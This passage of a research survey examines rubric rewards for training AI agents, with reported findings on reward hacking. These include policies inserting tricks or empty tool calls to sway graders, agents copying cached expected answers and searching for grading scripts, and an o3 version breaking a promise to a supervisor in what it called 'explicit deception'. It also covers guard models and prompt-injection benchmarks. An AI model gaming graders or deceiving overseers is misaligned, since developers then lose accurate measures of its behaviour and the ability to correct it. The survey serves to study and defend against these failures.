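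reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the response contains the trick, otherwise 0)

The trick was a particular set of words, a particular format, a phrase of blessing, or praise for the response itself. The researchers dated the start of hacking to the step at which two things had happened: the reward had pulled away from the plain rubric score, and the trick had become common among high-scoring responses. This occurred in six of the eight combinations of task and trick:

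| Task | Trick | Hacking began at step | Final test score | Score after training without the trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| Instructions | Format | 301 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 23.7 | 33.3 |
| Health | Blessing | 68 | 43.2 | 47.4 |
| Health | Particular words | 91 | 44.4 | 47.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 36.1 | 47.4 |

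The starting model scored 31.7 on the instruction test and 42.8 on the health test, so training made the model worse in four of the six runs.

Hacking tended to begin early when the trick already appeared in good responses. Over the first 60 steps, the odds of self-praise were only about half as high in successful responses as in unsuccessful ones, and the policy took more than 400 steps to exploit it. The tricks it found within about 100 steps were roughly as common in successful responses as in others. Six runs of one small model are weak evidence for a general rule, but the explanation makes sense, because training that reinforces good responses also reinforces whatever else they contain. All of these runs used the same grading model, so they don't show whether the tricks would work on a stronger one.

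If the rule holds for agents, their first tricks should look like diligence. Careful runs of the office task already include file reads and confirmation requests, so the assistant would probably learn to overdo those long before it learned to flatter the grader.

### Tool calls made for the grader

Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, provide the most direct evidence on tool calls. They train agents to repair software and carry out tasks on a command line. A run earns 1 if the final tests pass and −1 if they fail. Each stage of the work, such as reproducing a bug, also earns 1 or −1 for meeting its goal. Code checks some of these goals and a language model judges the rest. A third reward penalises individual steps, and code alone decides it. It applies to six kinds of empty action:

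- running the same command a third time in a row;
- running a command that does nothing or only waits;
- printing fixed text with a shell command;
- running a script that only prints fixed text;
- taking a step without any tool call before the end of the run;
- repeating a command within a stage when nothing has changed since.

The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter agent for 30 steps with and without these penalties. Without them, the agent learned to influence the stage verdicts by printing messages and repeating commands that only read data or did nothing. Repeated commands rose 66.8% above the starting model's level, and the agent made 18.7% more tool calls than the one trained with penalties. On SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of real software issues, the agent solved 44.0% of the problems before training, 49.4% after training without penalties, and 56.0% after training with them. The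 empty commands therefore eliminated just over half of the gain from training.

This happened even though tests still checked the finished work and the stage rewards had small weights (0.2 in failed runs and 0.5 in successful ones). Normalisation is a likely reason. When every run in a group fails its tests, a step gets −0.8 if its stage passed and −1.2 if it didn't. If half the steps are in stages that passed, GRPO turns these rewards into advantages of +1 and −1, whatever the weight. The policy then learns only from the stage verdicts, and an empty command that persuades the grader to pass a stage earns the same advantage as real progress. The penalty lowers the reward of an empty step in a passed stage from −0.8 to −1, so its advantage falls to about zero.

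The earlier evidence suggests that step-level rewards work better when a known answer anchors them, but the anchor has no effect within a group where every run has the same outcome.

Agents with access to files can look up the expected answer instead of doing the task. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes self-improving agents that listed a directory, found cached evaluation results and copied the expected answer word for word. The copying was discovered because the agents passed a test case that no agent could pass without cheating. In another case, an agent raised its grade by adopting the judge's preferred wording, while its precision at finding defects stayed the same.

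How the office assistant would exploit its rubric is a matter of inference, except that *Lean4AgenticRL* has already shown the needless commands in another setting. Three behaviours seem likely:

| Behaviour | How it could earn marks | What to log |
|---|---|---|
| Needless read-only checks | The item "opens at least one file before any deletion" passes whichever file the assistant opens | Reads per deletion; identical reads with no change in between; share of deleted files that the assistant had read |
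| Confirmation requests for everything | Asking is worth 1.0 in the original rubric and brevity only 0.3, and no item counts interruptions | Requests before irreversible actions and before harmless ones; requests for things the user has already approved |
| Reassuring remarks for the grader | The grader may accept "I have verified that nothing confidential is included" as evidence | Claimed checks with no matching tool call; the change in score when the grader can't see the remarks |

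A rise in these counts isn't necessarily a fault, since an assistant that has learned to be careful will also read more files. But if reads per deletion double while the share of deleted files that it read first stays at 40%, the extra reads aren't protecting anything. Requests for approval before deletions should rise as training succeeds, while requests before listing a folder should stay near zero. Users who were often asked to approve folder listings would learn to click "approve" without reading, which would make the requests before deletions less useful.

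Developers can test for remarks written for the grader by grading a sample of runs twice, once in full and once without the agent's comments, leaving only the tool calls, their arguments and the observations. If the difference between the two scores grows during training, the agent is earning marks for its comments that it doesn't earn for its actions. The grader could use the stripped version throughout for items about actions, but it still needs to see the final reply for items about that reply.

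These measurements are most useful when developers compare them over time. Wang, Hao and colleagues built a detection agent that reads training logs without knowing which trick they had planted. It compares early and late responses, forms a hypothesis and narrows down when the change began. It found the hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of when the hacking began differed from the reference by an average of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors that judged each step separately missed three runs each. A confirmation request before reading a file may look reasonable on its own, and only the trend would show that it has become a habit.

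### Making the rubric harder to exploit

The simplest remedy is to add an item that penalises a known trick. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) did this after earlier training had produced policies that flattered the user and praised their own answers. *RUBAS* similarly penalises empty reasoning, and evolving rubrics such as those in *DR Tulu* can add similar items during training. These penalties work only for tricks that somebody has already noticed. They are also easier to enforce with code than with a grader, because a grader can miss rephrased self-praise, but a program that reads the log will detect a repeated command.

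*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for exploits before training starts. One model writes a rubric, and an attacker writes a response that passes every item but does the task badly. In one example, a response names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and it passes because the rubric checks only the name. If a separate judge confirms that the defect is serious, another model revises the rubric. The revision is accepted only if the bad response now fails at least one item and a reviewer agrees that the valid items are intact. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without an accepted revision.

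Accuracy at picking the better of two responses averaged 77.1% over nine test sets with the repaired rubrics, compared with 70.1% for the unrepaired rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. Most of the gain over the unrepaired rubrics depended on having the attacker write out the bad response, since accuracy was 71.7% when it only described possible defects. The rubrics grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 items on one benchmark, which suggests that content matters more than length.

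Policies trained on the repaired rubrics came first in 13 of 15 comparisons, including every one that corrected for length or style. Yang and colleagues rightly call this indirect evidence against reward hacking, since good final results don't show whether an independent score peaked and then fell during training.

For the office assistant, the attacker would have to produce a whole run. It might ask for confirmation with "Shall I tidy up the folder?", wait for a yes, and delete the only copy of a contract. If this run earned full marks, the designer would know to require confirmation requests to name the files. The method would need a simulated folder so that the attacker couldn't invent convenient tool outputs.

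*Rubric Dropout* keeps the rubric's wording but removes a random 30% to 50% of the items from the reward at each training step, leaving at least three. All rollouts of a task lose the same items, so their scores remain comparable. A trick that satisfies only one item earns nothing when that item is removed, while a response that is better in many ways still scores well.

To measure the effect, the researchers had two models grade the same responses every 20 steps: the training grader, GPT-4o-mini, and a stronger independent one, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The score gap is the difference between the two models' scores. An over-claimed item is one that the training grader passes and the independent grader rejects. Without dropout, an 8-billion-parameter policy's independent score on hard medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training grader's score climbed to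 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to as much as 44 points. The table shows averages over steps 400 to 600, as percentages:

| Items dropped | Medicine: independent score | Medicine: over-claimed items | Science: independent score | Science: over-claimed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 40.4 | 50.4 | 37.3 |
| About 30% | 29.2 | 38.9 | 56.8 | 29.8 |
| About 50% | 30.1 | 37.2 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

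Dropout slows the decline but does not stop it. In science, the independent score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the rubric items dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The run without dropout peaked at 67.5% near step 200, so stopping it there would have produced a better model than continuing to train with dropout. If developers can occasionally check the model with an independent grader, using those checks to decide when to stop training seems more useful than dropout, though the two can be combined.

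The smaller differences in the table may also be due to chance, because nearly every figure comes from one training run. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model twice on medicine with the same dropout setting, and its later scores averaged 23.1% in one run and 26.2% in the other. Dropping similar items together beat dropping them separately by 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six comparisons, but the comparison with the largest gain uses the weaker of these two runs. The improvement of about seven points in science is harder to attribute to chance.

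Two variations lowered the independent score below that of the ordinary run. Dropping 60% of the items lowered it slightly, perhaps because too little of the rubric was left. Giving more weight to the items that best separated the rollouts lowered it further, to 27.0% in medicine. The policy may be learning to exploit those same items, which is a reason for caution about choosing items only by how well they separate rollouts.

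Randomly dropping rubric items can be dangerous when training an agent. If half the items are dropped at each step, "asks before deleting" is missing about half the time, and an unconfirmed deletion goes unpenalized in those updates. The researchers mention but haven't tested a version that always keeps certain items, which should include safety items. Dropout also can't make up for an item the rubric lacks, because every random selection comes from the same incomplete list.

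### Learning to side with the grader

Besides learning tricks for particular rubrics, the policy could learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one reinforcement-learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

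A model that wants to please its grader and one that wants to do what its developers intend behave identically when both want the same thing. The researchers therefore created a conflict. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that demands honesty. For the other copy, they reversed the two preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

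| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour depended far more on the grader than the early version's did. It wasn't simply less honest, since it kept its promise more often than the early version when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. In one transcript, it described its plan as "explicit deception" and went ahead. A second test, about falsifying reports, gave a similar result.

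The pattern also appeared with harmless choices such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to follow the grader over users, leadership or the law rose during training, while its choices in conflicts among the other three changed comparatively little. The increase was clear in short programming problems and weaker or uncertain in the more realistic agent tasks. This evidence comes from one model's training run, and rubrics weren't the focus. But training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests had a similar effect. On one of the style choices, that model's average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

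Even with a complete rubric and an accurate grader, an agent could learn to satisfy the rubric without behaving well. An office assistant that asks before deleting files because it expects a grader to check would earn the same reward as one that asks in order to protect the user's files, so training would not favor the second. The two would behave differently only when they believed that nobody was checking or that speed mattered most.

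An agent can look for the grading criteria instead of inferring them. Højmark and colleagues found that some versions of o3 searched for grading scripts or read them in up to a third of samples in some evaluations. Developers should therefore keep the rubric, the grader's prompt and any cached verdicts where the agent's tools can't reach them, and log attempts to find them.

Developers can't reliably test for the general tendency by telling the assistant in its prompt what the grader prefers. Models in the study sometimes recognised such a prompt as a test, and one chose the users' preference because it expected graders to reward that choice.

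## Do per-action rubrics miss harm that arises only in combination?

Keeping the rubric out of the agent's reach doesn't help if every tool call deserves its marks and the harm comes from how the calls fit together. A per-action rubric applies its items to one call at a time, so the grader may have no reason to fail any of them. This can happen in three ways:

| Kind of harm | Example | Why each call looks fine |
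|---|---|---|
| Harmful sequence | The office assistant reads a contract marked "confidential until signed", then emails the price to the accountant | It has to read files to sort them, and the email contains an ordinary-looking figure |
| Accumulation | An assistant makes ten payments of 1,000 in one day | Each payment is within the limit for a single payment |
| Harm spread over sessions or agents | One assistant deletes a contract because the archive has a copy, while another clears the archive because the folder has the original | Each assistant checked that another copy existed |

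These cases can all arise without an attacker, but someone who wants to misuse an agent can also split a harmful task into plausible steps. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) uses its title to describe runs in which every step passes its own check but the whole run breaks a rule. The paper gives definitions and worked examples from insurance and purchasing, but no experiments.

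### Why isolated scores miss the combination

Suppose a grader sees each call alone and gives call *a* a penalty *p(a)*, and the training code adds up the penalties. A run that reads the contract and then sends the email gets

P = p(read) + p(send)

If neither call deserves a penalty by itself, both terms are zero and so is the total. A more accurate grader would produce the same total, because zero is the correct score for each call judged alone.

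A per-action rubric can penalise the pair only by penalising at least one of the calls wherever it occurs. For a total penalty of 1, the designer could penalise each call by 0.5. An assistant that reads six confidential files and sends nothing would then lose 3, three times as much as the one that leaked the price.

Replacing the sum with a product or a veto doesn't help if the formula receives only passes and failures, because two passes from a run that leaks confidential material look the same as two passes from a harmless run. It would help to have the grader label each call separately, for example as "reads confidential material" or "sends something outside", and have code check whether both labels appear in the same run.

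GRPO can reinforce a leak that the rubric fails to penalize. Suppose quoting the price makes the email more useful, so the rollout that leaks it scores 0.90 and the other three, which don't leak it, score 0.80 each. The leaking rollout gets an advantage of +1.7, and the update reinforces both the read and the email.

### What the grader sees and what the items ask

The problem isn't per-call reward as such. Let *R(h)* be the score that a run would deserve if it ended after history *h*. Each call can then receive the change it causes:

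s_t = R(h_t) − R(h_(t−1))

When the code adds these up, the intermediate terms cancel and leave R(h_n) − R(h_0), the score of the whole run minus a constant. Per-call rewards can therefore reflect any judgement about a whole run, provided that the scoring of each call takes into account what came before it. In the contract example, *R* stays at 0 after the read and drops to −1 after the email, so the email gets the entire penalty. If the assistant had emailed the accountant about something else before opening the contract, neither call would get a penalty.

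A grader that reads the whole run can still miss combined harm if no rubric item covers the combined effect. Suppose a rubric allows at most 1,000 per payment and at most ten payment calls. An assistant can pay out 10,000 and pass both items. *RUBAS* has templates for both kinds of limit, and together they cap total spending, but only at the product of the two numbers. To cap the total at 2,500 while still allowing ten payments, the designer would have to lower the limit per payment to 250, which would block a legitimate invoice for 1,000.

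A rubric item can avoid this by checking the running total, such as "earlier payments plus this one come to no more than 2,500". This item allows two payments of 1,000 and one of 500, but fails a third payment of 1,000. Kurady and colleagues describe a similar case in which an agent makes three purchases of $90. Each is under the $100 limit per purchase, but the $270 total exceeds the daily limit of $250.

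The designer also has to decide how the penalty grows. If breaking the limit triggers a single fixed penalty, the third payment of 1,000 triggers all of it and the next seven add nothing, so the assistant has no reason to stop. Penalizing the excess works better, because the third payment then adds a penalty for going 500 over the limit, and each later payment adds a penalty for another 1,000.

Even so, the penalty may fall on the wrong call. If an assistant buys two unnecessary gadgets and then pays the rent, the rent payment crosses the limit. Kurady and colleagues point out that the order of the steps determines which one appears to be at fault. Penalizing only the call that crosses the limit could teach the assistant to skip the rent, whereas penalizing the whole trajectory would also discourage buying the gadgets, though less precisely.

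### Graders that judge a call in context

Two recent projects train models to judge a proposed tool call from the user's request, the available tools and all the earlier steps. These models are guards, which check a running agent's calls before they take effect, but a grader used in training could judge calls the same way.

Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, collected runs from existing safety tests and labelled each call safe, controversial or unsafe. Their guard, TS-Guard, answers three questions about a call: whether the user's request is harmful, whether the call follows from a prompt injection (instructions that someone has planted in a web page, file or other tool output), and whether the call is safe. They trained it with GRPO, deducting a third of the reward for each wrong answer. The table shows accuracy on single calls, counting controversial ones as unsafe:

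| Grader | AgentHarm (harmful requests) | ASB (mixed attacks) | AgentDojo (prompt injections) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 65.8% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 68.0% | 52.1% | 44.0% |
| TS-Guard, based on Qwen2.5-7B | 84.8% | 95.0% | 91.7% |

The 95.0% is the least surprising figure, because TS-Guard trained on other parts of ASB. AgentDojo is a harder test of generalisation, and its results show that graders that read the history can flag too many safe calls. GPT-4o caught every unsafe call there, but its accuracy implies that it also flagged 62% of the safe ones. Qwen flagged 78% of the safe calls and TS-Guard only 7%. Mou and colleagues found that many models also flag harmless calls once a planted instruction appears in the history.

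Errors like these would bias training. If a grader flags actions as suspicious whenever the history contains a private file, rollouts that open files before deleting them will score lower than rollouts that delete them unread. GRPO would then train the assistant to delete files without reading them.

In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce false alarms through the training data. For each example, a model plans a task with exactly one first unsafe action, and a simulator plays out the run. The method then goes back to just before that action and generates two safe continuations. In one, the agent refuses the risky action, and in the other it notices the risk and finishes the task another way. A fourth run uses the same tools in an unrelated, harmless task, so that the guard doesn't learn to treat a tool's name as a sign of danger.

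The safe and unsafe runs share the same history, so the guard has to examine the next action to distinguish them. This is useful, but the guard could separate many of these pairs by the action alone, without learning how harm arises from a combination. To learn that an email is harmless after one file and harmful after another, it needs pairs with the same call after different histories. The harmless runs that reuse the tools come closer to this, although their calls differ too.

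StepGuard has 4 billion parameters. It first imitates 3,000 written examples and then trains with a version of GRPO that gives more weight to whichever class, safe or unsafe, it currently judges less accurately. Zheng and colleagues tested it on both single calls and finished runs:

| Grader | Trained to judge | Single calls, average of two tests | Finished runs, average of three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
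| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Neither | 79.3% | 70.5% |
| AgentDoG, based on Qwen3-4B | Finished runs | 52.5% | 74.1% |
| TS-Guard | Single calls | 84.0% | 71.5% |
| StepGuard, based on Qwen3-4B | Both | 84.8% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Neither specifically | 81.3% | 83.0% |

Learning to judge finished runs seems to have made AgentDoG much worse at judging single calls than the model it started from. A developer therefore can't assume that a grader that does well on whole runs will work for a per-action rubric. But the two skills supported each other in StepGuard, where adding examples that stop partway through a run raised accuracy on finished runs from 80.4% to 83.8%, with the total number of training examples held constant.

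### How well can a grader judge a finished run?

A training grader can evaluate the complete run, so it should find harm from combinations of actions more easily than a guard, which must decide before each action happens. *BraveGuard* (2026), which trains guards for agents that operate computers, labels only complete runs because the danger of an action may depend on both earlier file access and later network activity.

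*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is a demanding test. It contains 1,000 simulated runs averaging nine turns, and 497 of them are unsafe. In some runs, a risk enters early and takes effect only several turns later. Each run has one safe-or-unsafe verdict and no labels for individual steps. Five people reviewed all the labels.

| Grader | Accuracy | Unsafe runs caught | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
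| Gemini-3-Flash | 76.4% | 71.0% | 18% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 75.5% | 73.8% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.7% | 87.1% | 40% |
| AgentDoG | 64.0% | 88.9% | 61% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 53.1% | 3.8% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Guard | 51.5% | 0.4% | 1% |

The last column follows from the other published figures. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3-Guard are built to detect harmful text and miss nearly all of the harm, presumably because little of the text in these runs is harmful in itself. The general models do much better, but they are still wrong about a quarter of the time, even when given the complete run.

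Graders are worse at explaining what went wrong than at judging whether a run was unsafe. GPT-5.4 identified the source of the risk in 33.6% of unsafe runs and the type of failure in 13.5%. A reward for the whole run needs only the verdict, but a step-level penalty also requires the grader to identify the call at fault.

Accuracy also depends on how the test is run, so figures from different papers aren't directly comparable. In Zheng and colleagues' comparison on ATBench, GPT-5.4 scored 65.9% and StepGuard scored 71.2%. StepSafe-8B, a newer guard, scored 71.7% in its own developers' test.

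Comparing results for single calls with results for finished runs also doesn't show which is easier to judge, because the cases differ. StepGuard's averages for the two are close, at 84.8% and 83.0%, but many of the single calls follow a prompt injection or an openly harmful request, while ATBench includes long runs with delayed effects. A fair comparison would need both kinds of label on the same runs. *HINTBench* (2026) has both for runs in which the user, tools and environment are benign and the agent itself causes the harm.

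### Does the history improve the grader's verdicts?

The most direct test would give one grader the same calls twice, once with the earlier steps and once without them. StepGuard's experiment with partial runs changes the training examples instead, so it doesn't show what the guard would miss without the earlier steps.

*BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents on long tasks, comes closer by judging the same runs from different amounts of evidence:

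| Evidence | Agreement with the final labels | Unsafe runs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Final reply only | 71% | 22% |
| Judgement by a model | 86% | 11% |
| Judgement by a model plus code checks on actions and their effects | 96% | 3% |

These figures support checking what the agent did as well as what it wrote. They probably overstate the accuracy of the fullest version, because its verdicts helped determine the final labels. The comparison also covers whole runs, so it doesn't measure how much a per-call grader gains from seeing earlier calls.

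*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) offers indirect evidence that the history contains usable information. Its method, ReDiR, adds a small encoder to an agent. Before each action, the encoder compresses the run so far into an internal signal and feeds it to the agent's model, whose weights stay fixed. The researchers first record the model's safe behaviour when a task's harmful goal is stated openly. They then train the encoder to produce the same behaviour when the goal is spread over several turns.

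Harmful tasks succeeded less than 8% of the time with ReDiR, compared with roughly 20% to 34% for the strongest competing defence. With tools the encoder hadn't seen in training, the rate stayed below 7%. These results aren't direct evidence about rubric grading, because ReDiR acts on the agent and doesn't produce a score. But they suggest that a model can often recognise a goal that was split into pieces once the pieces are brought together.

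### When does the evidence become strong enough?

Evidence of harm may build gradually, and a grader that reacts too early will penalise harmless calls. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) marks three points in each unsafe run: the first step when the risk is visible, the step that breaks the rule, and the last step when intervention can still prevent the harm. For the office assistant, these might be writing the confidential price into a summary, placing the summary in a folder that outsiders can open, and sending the accountant a link to it.

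The guard can let the agent continue, ask for clarification, or stop it, and its training reward depends on the stage. Before any risk is visible, continuing earns +1 and interrupting earns −1. Between the first sign of risk and the violation, asking earns +1 and stopping earns +0.5. From the violation onward, stopping is the best choice, and at the last step where harm is preventable, anything else earns −1. The training code compares each decision only with other decisions about the same call after the same history.

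The researchers tested guards on 4,033 runs from five benchmarks. A safe run counts as flagged if the guard intervened even once.

| Grader | Unsafe runs not stopped in time | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 17.5% |
| StepSafe-8B | 21.7% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 11.5% |
| StepSafe-4B | 27.6% | 20.0% |
| StepGuard | 32.7% | 21.5% |
| TS-Guard | 39.4% | 24.2% |
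| AgentDoG | 8.2% | 58.7% |

StepSafe-4B is better than StepGuard on both measures. AgentDoG stops the most harm only by interrupting most safe runs as well.

A grader that judges every call has more chances to make a mistake in a longer run. If it wrongly flags 2% of safe calls, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one call in 18% of runs of ten safe calls and 64% of runs of fifty. A rule that fails any run with a flagged call would therefore fail many long runs in which every call was safe.

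*PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that premature alarms are common even when models are given the whole history. It tested 16 models on 1,139 runs in which a hazard develops step by step. On average, the models interrupted 46.6% of the runs before the first sign of risk and interrupted too late in fewer than 1%. The best model, GPT-4o, chose a suitable moment and named the right type of risk in 40.7% of runs. The low rate of late interruptions is less impressive than it looks, because every run contained a hazard and a model that stopped each one at the first turn would never be late.

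Some of these alarms were reactions to single words. When the researchers replaced terms such as "transfer" and "knife" with neutral ones, Gemini-2.5-Pro went from stopping too early to stopping at the right time in 115 runs. Three open-weight models made the same change in 25 to 27 runs each. Per-call graders may also react to single words, and a payment agent can hardly avoid the word "transfer".

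Gu and colleagues reduce false alarms by having their guard write rules that explain why its recurring kinds of false alarm are harmless. They keep a rule only if it clears at least half of a sample of those false alarms and none of the most similar real violations. They tested the guard on pairs of safe and unsafe runs of the same task. It judged both runs correctly in 68.2% of pairs before it received feedback based on these rules and on annotated violations, and in 75.5% afterwards. A designer could likewise test each item in a training rubric against harmless runs that resemble violations.

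### Harm across sessions and agents

A grader can read an entire run and still miss harm that occurs across several runs. In an example from *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026), fifty purchasing agents are each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000, but the company can tolerate only $250,000 of exposure in a day. Checks on individual orders let the agents exceed that limit by a factor of 2.4, while a ledger shared by all fifty keeps them within it.

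The ledger has to handle simultaneous requests. If 500 remains in the budget and two agents each request 400, both requests can pass before either payment appears in the total. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, prevents this by checking the budget and reserving the amount in a single operation. It also keeps daily, weekly and monthly totals, so starting a new session doesn't reset the limit.

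Delegation creates a different gap, because the agent that carries out a task may never see the original request. In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave 49 harmful tasks to a principal agent that could pass instructions to a subordinate. With GPT-5 in both roles, the principal's instructions clearly preserved the harmful intent in only one task, yet the subordinate fully carried out its instructions in 18. Some of those instructions may have been harmless after the principal rewrote them. But when the researchers gave the subordinate tools, it made a malicious tool call in 17 of the 49 tasks.

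A grader that reads only the delegated instruction might well approve the subordinate's work. To catch the harm, it would need the original request and the records of both agents. But delegation doesn't always increase the danger. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fully complied with ten of the tasks when working alone. When it delegated, its subordinate fully carried out only two, mainly because the principal refused more often.

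Reinforcement learning can also miss combined harm because rollouts usually start from a fresh environment. An agent that spends 2,000 in every session is never trained on the effect of doing so five times in one day. Developers could start some rollouts with most of the day's budget already spent, or with the archive copy of a contract already deleted. The agent also needs a tool for looking up the current state. If it can't check what other agents have spent, it can't reliably predict when it will be penalized for exceeding the shared limit.

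### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to add rubric items about order and totals that code can check. *FinHarness* (2026), a safety system for financial agents, includes order in its per-call risk score. It assigns 0.60 to a critical change to a record without prior verification and 0.40 to a critical change that directly follows another. A call's score is the highest of several such signals, so a normal-looking amount can't offset a suspicious sequence of calls. But this method doesn't add up small risks across calls. If ten calls each have a risk of 0.3, each still scores 0.3, so the rubric needs a separate item for the running total.

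Rules about the order of calls are easy to make too broad. "Send nothing outside the company after reading a private file" would catch the leaked contract price, but it would also fail every good run of the office task, because the assistant must read files before it writes to the accountant. The policy could satisfy the rule by not reading the files. It would be better for code to detect the sequence and send only those few calls to a grader, which would check whether the email reveals anything from the private files.

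Limits on totals also block legitimate work. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) tested a loss budget for agents that trade on a blockchain. In one attack, each trade lost about 1.8%, which the per-transaction rules allowed. Without a guard, the attacker gained between $5,700 and $10,800. In the nine variants where trades went through, the budget kept the gain below $4,800, but it resets every session. It also refused 9 of 200 harmless transactions (4.5%). These refusals affected three of the five test sessions, each after 23 or more transactions. In training, a limit set too low would penalise the longest and most productive runs.

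Some rules are best checked at the end. Kurady and colleagues describe an insurance process in which a manager must review any customer with more than $250,000 in past losses. The check runs when the file shows $210,000. A later document adds $75,000, but the check isn't run again. A rubric item such as "another copy exists" may also pass before each of two deletions if the grader only looks at the original folder listing. A program that checks the final state of the folder and archive will detect that no copy is left.

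Rubric items about the whole run, like fixed safety items, need a set share of the reward, or an agent could dilute their effect by adding harmless calls. A veto, which gives a run the lowest score if it fails the item, would be stronger, but the ATBench results show that it is risky to base one on a general question such as "was this run safe?" With GPT-5.4 as the grader, that veto would have given the lowest score to 40% of the safe runs.

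Long histories are also expensive to read. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, these are the totals for one rollout when the grader judges every call, with a single reading of the finished run for comparison:

| What the grader reads | 10 calls | 50 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Full history before each call | 55,000 tokens | 1,275,000 tokens |
| Current step and the two before it | 27,000 | 147,000 |
| Current step and a 50-token note on each earlier one | 12,250 | 111,250 |
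| Finished run, once | 10,000 | 50,000 |

A short window saves tokens but drops the earlier steps needed to detect delayed harm. *SafeMobile* (2025), which guards agents that operate phones, keeps the two most recent steps. If an assistant read the contract at step 2 and sent the email at step 9, such a guard couldn't connect the two actions.

Notes on the earlier steps can preserve that information, depending on who writes them. A model may summarise the run accurately each time and still drop the detail that matters. In one of Kurady and colleagues' examples, an insurance file mentions a past loss that is still under investigation. A later summary keeps the amount but omits the investigation, and by the time the file reaches the reviewer, four of the five important facts are missing. The office assistant's equivalent would be a note that records "read the contract" but not that the contract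 was confidential.

Having code write the notes directly from the log is safer. The notes should list the files the agent opened and their confidentiality labels, the recipients of each message, the amounts paid, and the user's approvals. The code should never build a new note from an old summary, and each entry should point to the original step so that the grader can read the full text before failing a call. This won't catch everything, because many files have no confidentiality label and an agent can paraphrase a secret in words that match nothing in the log. In those cases, a grader still has to read the email alongside the file it drew on.

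## Does training on such rubrics make agents safer?

A rubric can cover single calls, sequences and running totals without making the trained agent safer. *RUBAS* provides the most direct test of whether training on a rubric improves safety. Training with its rubric lowered measured risk in all three models tested. However, a much simpler reward achieved most of that reduction in two of them. Code also checked almost every rubric item, so the results depend little on a model's judgement.

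### The *RUBAS* experiment

GPT-5.1 wrote the 2,353 training tasks, of which 2,000 were harmful, 235 sensitive and 118 benign. For most of the harmful and sensitive tasks, it combined a kind of harm, such as financial loss, with a way for agents to fail, such as putting untrusted text into a tool's arguments. The tasks drew on 82 simulated environments with 805 tools. GRPO training made three passes through the data. In each pass, the policy attempted every task eight times, with at most four turns of output per attempt. Training Qwen3-8B took about 3.5 hours on eight GPUs.

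The researchers compared the rubric with four alternatives:

- Simple rules, which they adapted from a design that Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025) describe in *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*. A run earns 1 for refusing a harmful task without calling any tool, for calling only safe tools on a sensitive task, or for calling any tool on a benign one.
- A guard model, Qwen3Guard, which reads the request and the final reply and returns a single verdict of 1 or −1.
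- DPO on pairs of responses. The *RUBAS* reward picked the best and worst of 12 responses that Qwen3-8B had written to each task.
- Supervised fine-tuning on safe runs by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Four benchmarks measured safety. Agent-SafetyBench has 2,000 cases covering ten ways for agents to fail. InjecAgent plants malicious instructions in tool outputs, AgentHarm makes openly harmful requests, and the researchers used the part of Agent Security Bench that puts the attack in the user's prompt. "Average risk" is the plain average of the four risk scores. A fifth benchmark, BFCL, measured how accurately the agent calls tools on harmless tasks. Each cell gives average risk, then tool-use accuracy, as percentages:

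| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 / 83.7 | 54.8 / 85.3 | 37.1 / 68.4 |
| Simple rules | 24.2 / 80.8 | 26.4 / 81.2 | 24.6 / 0.0 |
| Guard model | 26.0 / 79.2 | 27.7 / 82.3 | 20.7 / 0.0 |
| DPO | 37.6 / 60.7 | 11.8 / 0.2 | 6.9 / 0.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.1 / 57.6 | 38.1 / 57.0 | 36.8 / 65.0 |
| *RUBAS* | 15.9 / 79.5 | 24.8 / 82.5 | 28.2 / 71.0 |

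An accuracy near zero means training broke the model, which then mostly repeated itself or failed to call tools. Among the models that still worked, those trained with *RUBAS* had the lowest average risk in every column. Risk fell most for Qwen3-8B, which lost 4.2 points of tool-use accuracy. It fell least for GLM-4.7-Flash, but that model also got slightly better at calling tools, while three of the four alternatives to *RUBAS* broke it.

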